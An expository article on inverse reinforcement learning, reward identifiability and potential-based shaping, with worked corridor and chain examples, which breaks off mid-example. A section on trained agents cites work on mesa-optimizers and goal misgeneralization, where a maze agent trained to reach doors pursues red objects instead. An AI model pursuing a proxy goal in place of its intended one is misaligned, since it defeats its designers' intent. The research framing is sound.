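# Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning and the objectives of trained agents

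## Inferring a reward and training an agent on one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score, called a reward, that a designer chooses. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out which reward would explain its behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a map from reward functions to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that map.

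Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so the inverse problem has no unique answer. Theorists have worked out, often exactly, which rewards an observer cannot tell apart. Trained agents raise what looks like much the same question. A system that scores well on its training reward might be pursuing that reward, or something that only coincided with it during training, or it might have nothing worth calling an objective. It is less clear how far the theorems about observers help answer this question.

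### States, actions and rewards

Both problems use the same formal setting, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states of the environment, a set of actions the agent can take, and the dynamics, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. A reward function assigns a number to every step. In the most general version, the number depends on the state, the action and the next state. Some authors let it depend on the state alone, and this choice affects the theorems.

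A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when the trajectory never ends. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and there may be several optimal policies.

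A robot in a corridor of three cells can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Arriving or staying in the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, the other cells give 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the robot starts in the middle and always steps right, its total discounted reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 10. If it starts in the left-hand cell, it gets the same rewards one step later, for a total of 9. No policy does better from any cell, so always stepping right is optimal.

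### The observer's problem

Suppose the observer knows the corridor and the discount factor, sees the robot always step right, and wants to know its reward. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought this problem into machine learning, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it an early formal treatment. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: modelling how humans and animals learn, and obtaining a reward function for training an artificial agent.

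*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. They had good reason to want the actual reward and not just any reward that fits, because people change their behaviour when the rules around them change, and a pattern that fits their current behaviour may not predict what they do under new rules.

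Ng and Russell began by characterising every reward for which a given policy is optimal. In each state, compare the policy's own action with each alternative, assuming that the agent goes back to the policy from the next step on. If no such one-step deviation raises the expected return, the policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition, for rewards that depend only on the state, as

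$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$ for every action $a$.

Here $R$ is the list of rewards, and $P_a$ and $P_\pi$ are the tables of transition probabilities under action $a$ and under the policy. The middle factor adds up discounted future reward.

If $R = 0$, the left-hand side is zero for every policy, so the condition always holds. Every policy earns a return of 0 and is therefore optimal. The zero reward explains a robot that always steps right, one that always steps left and one that tosses a coin equally well. The same is true of any constant reward. This is the simplest sense in which IRL is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique solution. Cao and colleagues credit Russell with noticing this in 1998.

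Excluding constant rewards does not solve the problem. Let the rewards for the left-hand and right-hand cells stay at 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the reward for arriving in the middle. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the condition implies that always stepping right is optimal for every $m$ from −9 to 1. The middle cell's reward could equal the goal's, or it could be a penalty nine times the size of the goal's per-step reward. The robot crosses the cell in either case because it then receives the goal's reward at every later step.

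Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions degeneracy, and they chose among the candidates by taking the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. A common version of the rule also subtracts a penalty on the size of the rewards, with a weight $\lambda$ that the observer sets. In the corridor, if the end cells stay at 0 and 1 and $m$ may range from −1 to 1, this rule gives $m = -1$ when $\lambda$ is below 1.8 and $m = 0$ when it is above. The robot behaves identically in both cases, so whether the middle cell counts as harmful or neutral depends on the observer's choice of $\lambda$.

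All of this assumes that the robot is optimal. An observer always needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour, and that model can be wrong in ordinary ways. Leike and colleagues give the example of somebody who wants a coffee every morning at eight. Asking for it is much easier than getting up to make coffee at eight for several days so that a machine can infer the wish. An observer who reads all behaviour as direct pursuit of reward will misread a person who asks for the coffee instead.

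### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity about the reward may be harmless, depending on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test for whether it is harmless for a given use. A reward is partially identifiable when even unlimited data narrow it only to a set of candidates. To describe the set, let $f$ be the function that maps a reward to data. $f(R)$ might be the optimal policy for $R$ in IRL, or a ranking of trajectories in a system that learns from human comparisons.

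If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of that kind of data can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The function $f$ partitions the space of rewards into equivalence classes, each containing all the rewards that share one output. An invariance is a change to the reward that leaves the output unchanged. Doubling every reward, for example, is an invariance of the optimal policy but not of the return, which also doubles.

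Let $g$ be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward. The data suffice for computing $g$ if any two rewards that give the same data also give the same value of $g$. Equivalently, $g$ must be constant on each equivalence class of $f$. The observer can then compute $g$ correctly from any reward in the class that matches the data.

In the corridor, the test can pass or fail on the same data, depending on which policy the observer wants. Let $f$ give the optimal policies in the corridor as it stands. If the observer wants a policy for that same corridor, $g$ is the same function as $f$, and the test passes trivially. Now suppose the observer wants the optimal policy for the corridor with a wall between the middle and right-hand cells. The rewards with $m = 0.5$ and $m = -0.5$ give identical data in the open corridor. In the walled one, a robot that starts on the left should move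 to the middle and stay there under the first reward, but remain on the left under the second. The data from the open corridor therefore don't determine the policy the observer wants, and the test fails.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's invariances. If two rewards produce the same intermediate quantity, no further processing of that quantity can distinguish them. The test assumes unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. The second assumption is strong, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit the usual models perfectly.

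Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity, which the walled corridor illustrates. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, always produces an equivalent reward. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) is equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because subtracting 1 from each value and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial, like the choice between stating a price in dollars or cents.

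They put constant rewards under the same heading, but for a slightly different reason. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is not equivalent to an ordinary one. However, no experiment can rule it out, because any behaviour is consistent with it. Their definition of successful identification therefore requires finding the right equivalence class only when the agent's true reward is not constant.

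The other kind, experimental unidentifiability, occurs when two rewards imply the same behavior in every environment the observer has tried but different behavior in some untried one. The unknown $m$ in the corridor is an example. Fixing the end cells at 0 and 1 already sets the units and zero point, so different values of $m$ are different incentives, and the wall distinguishes positive values from negative ones.

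Amin and Singh give the example of a grid maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Either only x is rewarding, or another square, y, also gives a small reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. An observer can't tell which is true from the original maze. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding. In a further arrangement, the agent goes to y when x is eleven or more steps away and y is four or fewer, which shows roughly how large y's reward is.

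Their division is clearest for rewards that depend only on the state. If rewards can depend on whole transitions, further changes to the reward preserve the optimal policies in every environment. The best known of these is potential shaping.

### The learner's problem

Training, by contrast, starts with a reward that the designers know. An algorithm uses this reward to adjust the learner's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, and the parameters then determine the learner's behaviour. People observe that behaviour and ascribe an objective to it only afterwards. Once training stops, the training reward affects what the system does only through the parameters it helped to produce.

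People mean several things by the objective of such an agent, and these are easily confused. The training reward is the function the designers used. The behavioural objective is a reward function the agent's behaviour appears to optimise. An internal objective, if the agent has one, is a representation inside it that it uses to rank outcomes and choose actions.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of how the training reward and an agent's behavioural objective could differ. An agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" assign the same reward to everything that occurs in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, go to a red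 object, or wander aimlessly. If it heads competently for the red objects, its behavioural objective is to reach red things, even though it was trained with a reward for reaching doors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of failure "goal misgeneralization".

Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective as what perfect IRL would recover from the system. Even perfect IRL generally recovers a set of rewards, so the behavioural objective is, strictly speaking, one member of that set. Langosco and colleagues allow for this by inferring a probability distribution over candidate objectives. They start from a prior over reward functions and a model of how likely each trajectory is under each reward, then update on the trajectories that the agent produces.

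Every system also has a behavioural objective, because it perfectly optimises the reward that is 1 whenever it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this is true even of a bottle cap. So we would want some evidence that a system's behaviour is goal-directed before ascribing a goal to it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues (2018) adapt IRL to return, in place of a reward, the probability that a trajectory comes from an agent acting on some reward rather than from a device with a fixed way of responding.

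Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it, which they call the mesa-objective. This is one account of an internal objective, and it is demanding because it requires both search and explicit representation, and a trained network might have neither. The maze agent could be considering routes and scoring them by whether they end at something red, or it could have learned reflexes that turn it towards red patches on the screen. The two designs might behave identically in the training mazes, but only the first has a mesa-objective by this definition, because whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its inputs and outputs.

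According to *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024), ordinary reinforcement learning usually starts with a known or observed reward in an unknown domain, while someone learning from an expert's behaviour typically lacks the reward but may know the dynamics. The following comparison of the two problems also includes the ascription of objectives.

| | Observer | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| What is known | The agent's behaviour, often the dynamics, and an assumed behavioural model | The training reward, the training environments and the algorithm |
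| What is unknown | The reward behind the behaviour | The behavioural objective of the trained agent, and whether it has an internal one |
| What generates the data | An agent that already has a reward and acts on it | The learner's own changing policy, with the training reward scoring each step |
| What selects among candidates | The observer's rule: a margin, a penalty or a prior | The training process, including the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm |

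"Inductive biases" in the last row are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to mostly determine whether an agent learns the intended objective or a proxy for it. They also compare this problem to IRL, citing Amin and Singh, and say that something similar to unidentifiability can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning when features of the environment are correlated with reward in training but not later.

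## Potential shaping: rewards that differ but share their optimal policies

Designers often use reward shaping, which adds extra reward during training to speed up learning, such as a small bonus for each step towards a distant goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of bonus that never changes which policies are optimal, and traced some well-known bugs to other kinds of bonus.

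In lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates such a bug with a bicycle on a short row of positions. Every move earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the end of the row earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 with a more realistic simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to drive in circles around its starting point.

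The remedy is to penalize moves away from the goal by as much as the bonus for moves towards it. In Klassen's example, a forward move then yields 2 and a backward move −4, so a round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

### The theorem and its proof

The general version assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward to

$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

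Here $s'$ is the next state. The theorem is that $R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal policies for any dynamics and any potentials.

To prove this, add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the same cancellation happens at every state in between. Only the two ends remain:

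$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$.

If the trajectory goes on forever, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of policies. A policy that falls short of the best return by 0.1 under $R$ also falls short by 0.1 under $R'$.

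A small example with $\gamma = 0.9$ shows the cancellation. An agent starts in $s_0$. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going right gives no reward and leads to $s_1$, where the next step ends the episode with a reward of 2. The potential is 10 at $s_1$ and 0 at both $s_0$ and the terminal state.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left from $s_0$ to the end | 1 | 1 |
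| Right from $s_0$ to $s_1$ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| From $s_1$ to the end | 2 | 2 + 0 − 10 = −8 |
| Return of going left | 1 | 1 |
| Return of going right | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 9 + 0.9 × (−8) = 1.8 |

The individual rewards look very different, but going right is worth 1.8 in both versions.

If an episode ends after finitely many steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ need not vanish, and the agent's choices can affect where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how the theorem can then fail. In its example, an agent chooses between an ending with reward 0 and one with reward 100. If the first ending has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, their shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the worse ending has the higher shaped reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. The potential must therefore be zero wherever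 an episode stops, including when it stops because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, adding a difference of potentials is the only change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. The paper notes that further assumptions about the environment may make other changes safe.

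One way to see why is to take a bonus $F(s,s')$ that depends on the two states of a step, and to let $e$ be a state in which the episode ends. Compare the bonus for going straight from $s$ to $e$ with the discounted bonus for going there by way of $s'$:

$D = F(s,s') + \gamma F(s',e) - F(s,e)$.

Suppose $D$ is not zero. A designer who doesn't know the dynamics cannot rule out an environment in which the agent at $s$ must choose between exactly these two routes. Let the only original reward be $D/2$, for taking the direct route. The direct route's advantage over the detour is then $D/2$ under the original reward and $-D/2$ once the bonus is added. The bonus therefore changes which route is better, whether $D$ is positive or negative.

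The bonus is safe in every such environment only if $D$ is zero for all pairs of states. $F$ is then a difference of potentials, with $\Phi(s) = -F(s,e)$. Bonuses that also depend on the action fail in a similar way, because two actions leading to the same state could earn different bonuses.

### A larger class when the dynamics are fixed

An observer often knows the dynamics, and a single known environment tolerates many more changes to the reward. Skalse and colleagues characterise all of them. They call a change from $R_1$ to $R_2$ an optimality-preserving transformation if some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

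$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under $R_1$. The expectation is over the next state.

$\Psi(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ under the new reward. The condition requires the old optimal actions to achieve this return and all other actions to fall short of it. We can therefore construct every such reward by choosing any value of $\Psi$ for each state, setting the rewards of the optimal actions so that they achieve it, and giving each other action any expected reward low enough that its return falls short of $\Psi(s)$.

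Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies in a given environment if and only if such a transformation connects them. An observer who sees an optimal agent use all of its optimal actions can therefore identify the reward up to such a transformation, but no further.

In the chain, raising the reward for going left from 1 to 1.7 is an optimality-preserving transformation, because going right is still worth 1.8. Potential shaping could not produce this change, because it shifts the value of both actions at $s_0$ by the same amount. The gap between them would stay at 0.8, whereas raising the reward shrinks it to 0.1. The transformation also may not preserve optimality if the discount factor changes. At 0.8, going right would be worth only 1.6, so going left would become optimal.

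The size of this gap can matter for a learner. An algorithm that stops improving once it is within 0.2 of the best return might settle for going left after the change, but not before. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms in practice often have no guarantee of finding a global optimum, and suggest that preserving the whole ordering of policies, as potential shaping does, may be prudent.

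A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, so it takes better actions more often but not always. If the agent follows such a policy, an observer can also detect the change from 1 to 1.7, because the agent would go left more often as the gap narrows. Potential shaping remains undetectable even then, since it leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged, as Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

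They also claim that no other additive change does so, which seems too strong. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 1 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 1 from the reward for reaching the other leaves the action's expected reward, and hence the policy, unchanged. Such a change is generally not a difference of potentials. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues for soft-optimal policies allows these changes, which they call S'-redistribution.

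### How shaping changes the path of learning

The policies so far have been optimal, or soft-optimal, for a given reward. A learner starts with a poor policy and changes it gradually, and two rewards with the same optimal policies could in principle lead it along quite different paths. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) works out exactly how these paths are related for Q-learning, a standard algorithm.

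Q-learning keeps a table of estimates. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a new estimate, based on the reward $r$ it has just received and the best entry for the next state:

$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)]$.

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the move.

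Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives the shaping bonus and starts from some table $Q_0$. The other receives only the original reward but starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. He proves that if both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every step.

The proof is by induction. If the changes so far have been equal, each of the second learner's entries is higher than the first learner's by the potential of its state. In the bracket above, this raises the discounted estimate for the next state by $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the entry being subtracted by $\Phi(s)$. The net effect is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is the bonus the first learner receives. The two brackets are therefore equal, and so are the updates.

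Throughout training, the two learners' tables differ by the same amount for every action in a state. Any rule that depends only on the differences between a table's entries for that state therefore gives both learners the same action probabilities. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest entry, doing so except for occasional random actions, and softmax, which gives actions with higher entries a greater probability. An observer could not tell from their behaviour which learner was receiving the bonus.

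The result requires learners with a table that has a separate entry for each state and action, the same learning rate, and a suitable rule for choosing actions. Wiewiora says that the result extends to related temporal-difference algorithms, and leaves continuous state spaces to future work. The potential must also stay fixed. Müller and Kudenko (2025) say in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a potential that changes during training still preserves the optimal policy, but that a different starting table can no longer reproduce its effect.

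Shaping a Q-learner is thus the same as giving it different initial guesses. Q-learning converges to the correct values from any initial table if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Under those conditions, shaping cannot change the values the learner converges to, but it can greatly affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora points out that if the initial guesses are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, sufficiently high guesses reduce this to polynomial time.

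The requirement to keep trying every action is easy to overlook. Suppose two learners in the chain start with all entries at zero and a learning rate of 0.5. Each tries going right once and left once, then always takes whichever action has the higher entry.

Under the original reward, the first attempt at going right leaves its entry at 0, because that step gives no reward and the learner has not yet learned that $s_1$ is valuable. Going left then raises its entry to 0.5, and the learner goes left from then on. Under the shaped reward, the first attempt at going right raises its entry to 4.5. This learner keeps going right, and the entry eventually settles at 1.8, still higher than the entry for going left. The two rewards have the same optimal policy, but the learners end up with different policies because they stopped exploring.

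### Learned values are not invariant

Learners trained on the original and shaped rewards store different values even when they end up with the same policy. If $V(s)$ is the expected return from a state under the original reward, the value under the shaped reward is $V(s) - \Phi(s)$, and $Q(s,a)$ shifts by the same amount. According to Klassen's slides, this holds for every policy, not just the optimal one. Adamczyk and colleagues derive the same shift for soft-optimal agents.

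In the chain, the value of $s_1$ is 2 under the original reward and −8 under the shaped one. Both are correct because they measure only the reward still to come after $s_1$, and under the shaped reward, the agent has already collected a reward of 9 on the way there.

Someone who knows the values can therefore distinguish between rewards that share an optimal policy. The expected reward for a step is $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted expected value of the next state. For going right under the shaped reward, this gives 1.8 − 0.9 × (−8) = 9, which is the shaped reward itself. Skalse and colleagues prove that the values $Q(s,a)$ of any policy determine the reward up to S'-redistribution alone, so shaping that changes any expected reward also changes these values.

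Many reinforcement learning systems have a critic, which estimates values during training, alongside an actor, which chooses actions. An analyst who saw the shaped critic assign −8 to $s_1$ might conclude that the agent had learned to avoid that state, even though it goes there every time. Experiments that treat a critic's values as evidence of an agent's goal, such as one on the video game CoinRun, could mislead in the same way. Comparing the values of different actions in the same state is safer, because the potential cancels out.

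### Agents that cannot look far enough ahead

The theorem also assumes that the agent takes the whole future into account. Suppose an agent in the chain chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Under the original reward, going left gives 1 and going right gives 0, so it goes left. Shaping keeps the reward for going left at 1 but raises the reward for going right to 9, so the agent goes right, even though the optimal policy has not changed.

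Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, explain this with the same sum that proves the theorem. If a planner looks only $H$ steps ahead, the bonus adds $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return of each plan. The second term is the same for all plans, but the first depends on where the plan stops. Shaping therefore has the same effect as adding an estimate of future reward at the last state the planner considers, as chess programs do when they evaluate a position several moves ahead.

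How well the planner acts depends on how accurately the potential estimates the true value. With a potential of 2 at $s_1$, its true value, the one-step planner would compare 1 with 1.8 and choose correctly. A potential of 10 also leads to the correct choice here, but only because the error favours the better action. If going left earned 5 instead of 1, left would be optimal, but a planner using the potential of 10 would still go right.

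The equivalence class and the observer's mistakes both depend on how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. A limited agent can reduce ambiguity, because an observer who knows that it looks one step ahead can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one by watching a single choice at $s_0$. If the observer wrongly assumes that the agent is optimal, however, a left turn will suggest that going left is worth at least as much as going right.

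### When a different reward works better

If shaping can improve a limited agent's behaviour, rewards that change the optimal policy might too. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) approached this as a question about evolution. They defined an agent's optimal reward as the one that leads it to score highest over its lifetime on a separate measure of fitness.

In one experiment, a Q-learning agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry, so it had to keep eating, but it could not eat while thirsty. Drinking did not directly increase fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

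Many of these rewards produced fitter agents than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all that did so penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 on a scale where rewards ranged from −1 to 1. Some rewards made relieving thirst too attractive, which kept the agent well supplied with water but lowered its fitness. The most useful reward therefore included thirst, which mattered only as a means to eating, and had to weight it fairly precisely.

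In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested more directly whether the benefit comes from the agent's limitations. They simulated a bird searching for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The alternative rewards also rewarded the bird for actions it had not taken recently in its current location, which encouraged it to explore systematically when no worm was within its planning range.

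The bird never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to find a worm. When it could look that far, no alternative reward beat the designer's. When it could not plan at all, it moved at random, and rewards made no difference. At planning depths in between, the alternatives helped a great deal, sometimes as much as looking two steps further ahead.

In a second version, the bird could plan far ahead but couldn't see the worm until reaching it. With the designer's reward, the bird ate almost nothing, far less than a bird moving at random. The best alternative reward raised its intake to 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.115 for an agent that kept track of where it had searched. That reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing something new as to eating.

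Sorg and colleagues call these alternatives internal rewards, because the agent uses them in its own planning. The designer installs this objective and knows what it is, unlike any internal objective that a network might acquire through training. But the experiment shows that good performance on the designer's reward does not imply that the agent is pursuing that reward, since the bird that ate the most worms was mainly pursuing novelty.

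The best internal reward for one environment may also work in others. In two further environments, the bird's model of the world was inaccurate in certain places, and the most successful rewards penalised it for going there. A reward tuned in the first environment produced 0.078 worms per step in the second, compared with 0.034 for the designer's reward and 0.081 for a reward tuned for the second environment. Sorg and colleagues describe this as a small and preliminary illustration. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) later introduced a method that adjusts the agent's reward by gradient ascent, using the experience the agent gains during its lifetime.

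Potential-based shaping gives the same total bonus to any two plans of equal length with the same first and last states, whatever happens in between, while a general reward can treat them differently. In their paper on planning agents, Sorg and colleagues show that potentials are enough if a short horizon is the planner's only limitation, because the right potential corrects for it completely. But planners that also estimate outcomes from random samples make errors throughout the plan. In the paper's experiments, rewards that could depend on the whole path compensated for these errors better than potentials did.

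### Shaping in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of estimates, so designers can no longer set each initial value separately. Müller and Kudenko show how much these initial values matter, even with a seemingly ideal potential. In a 25-by-25 grid, they set each state's potential to its true optimal value. Every optimal action then had a shaped reward of zero and every other action had a negative reward, so the immediate reward alone identified the best action.

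The learner still failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when all its estimates started at 1 or at −1. At 1, it had to try every action before it could identify the best one, while at −1 it could settle on the first mediocre action whose reward was better than expected. Learners that started at zero found a good policy quickly but took much longer to become stable, because they could not distinguish an optimal action from an untried one.

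The first time a learner tries an action, it raises that action's estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)$ times the initial estimate. Müller and Kudenko therefore propose adding a constant to the potential of every state except terminal ones. This shifts the shaped reward by the same amount on every step except those that end an episode, without changing the optimal policy. Because the steps that end an episode are shifted differently, all endings can look attractive early in training, or all can look unattractive. They confirmed their analysis in grid worlds and applied it with neural networks to two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

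They also describe a limitation of potentials that vary continuously. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a current potential of 100, a step must raise the potential by more than about 1.01 to earn a positive bonus, so the learner receives a penalty for smaller steps in the right direction. This does not change the optimal policy, but a learner with limited training time may not find that policy.

These results concern how quickly an agent learns its training task. Whether shaping affects behaviour outside the training distribution is a separate empirical question that neither the invariance theorem nor measurements of learning speed can settle. In a Q-table, entries for states the learner never visits keep their initial values, so a shaping bonus cannot change what the learner would do there. A network's response to an unfamiliar state depends on weights fitted to other states. Shaping changes the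 values those weights have to fit and may also change which states the agent visits during training, so two networks that choose the same actions throughout training could still choose differently in an unfamiliar state.

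## A reward learned in one environment and optimised in another

An observer can predict an agent's behaviour in its current environment from a record of its policy, without knowing its reward. The reward becomes useful when the environment changes. For example, a record of the roads commuters take does not show where they will drive once a bridge closes, but someone who knew how they weigh time against tolls could predict their new routes.

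Cao and colleagues connect this idea to the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas argued that an econometric model consists of the decision rules that people find optimal under current conditions. A new government policy changes those conditions and therefore the rules, so a model fitted to the old rules may wrongly predict the policy's effects. Economists therefore want to know the actual reward behind people's behaviour.

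The observer can infer the reward only from behaviour in the old environment. As with the walled corridor, rewards that fit this behaviour equally well may lead to different optimal behaviour in the new environment.

### What soft-optimal behaviour leaves open

A soft-optimal agent reveals more about its reward than an optimal one, because its action frequencies depend on how much the actions' returns differ. The same is true of a Boltzmann policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$. Here $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage, its return minus the best available return, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. The two policies differ because a soft-optimal agent also counts the entropy bonuses it will collect later.

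Economists usually explain noisy choices differently, by assuming that an agent maximises its reward plus a random private shock to the payoff of each action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this produces exactly the soft-optimal policy when the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution. No record of states and actions can then distinguish the two explanations, so results about soft-optimal agents also apply to this economic model.

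Skalse and colleagues prove that soft-optimal and Boltzmann policies both determine the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution if

$\sum_{s'} \tau(s'\mid s,a)\,[R_1(s,a,s') - R_2(s,a,s')] = 0$

for every state and action, where $\tau(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. In words, the two rewards have the same average over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either case has the same expected value as a reward of −54 for reaching A and 56 for reaching B. Expected returns depend only on this average, so they cannot distinguish the two. If a transition has probability zero, its reward has no effect on the average and can take any value.

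Ambiguity in the learned reward does not matter while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, given unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, every reward consistent with the data ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

### When the dynamics change

Now suppose the same action leads to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. The first reward still has an expected value of 1, but the second has an expected value of 0.6 × (−54) + 0.4 × 56 = −10. An observer who inferred the second reward would now advise against the action, even though its true value has not changed.

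Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the dynamics change. However we assign numbers to the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments, some reward in the class has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment.

The proof uses only two equations for each such state and action. The rewards for the possible next states must add up to the old expected reward when weighted by the old probabilities, and to the chosen number when weighted by the new ones. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

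Smaller changes in the dynamics require more extreme rewards to produce the same effect. If the new probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, an expected reward of −10 would require rewards of −549 and 551. An observer who knew that all rewards lay between $-B$ and $B$ would therefore know that an action's expected reward could shift by at most $B$ times the sum of the absolute changes in its transition probabilities. This helps only if the true differences between actions are large compared with that shift.

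Skalse and Abate show that if the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution, and the dynamics change for even one state and action, then some pair of rewards fits the same data but has different optimal policies in the new environment. They also measure how far apart such rewards can be, using a distance that compares how two rewards order policies and bounds the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong one. For any observed behaviour, the largest distance between rewards that fit the data reaches the maximum of 1 in the new environment, even if the two environments are nearly identical.

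The example is a grid whose edges wrap around. The original environment is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. In the new environment, the agent always moves in the direction it intends.

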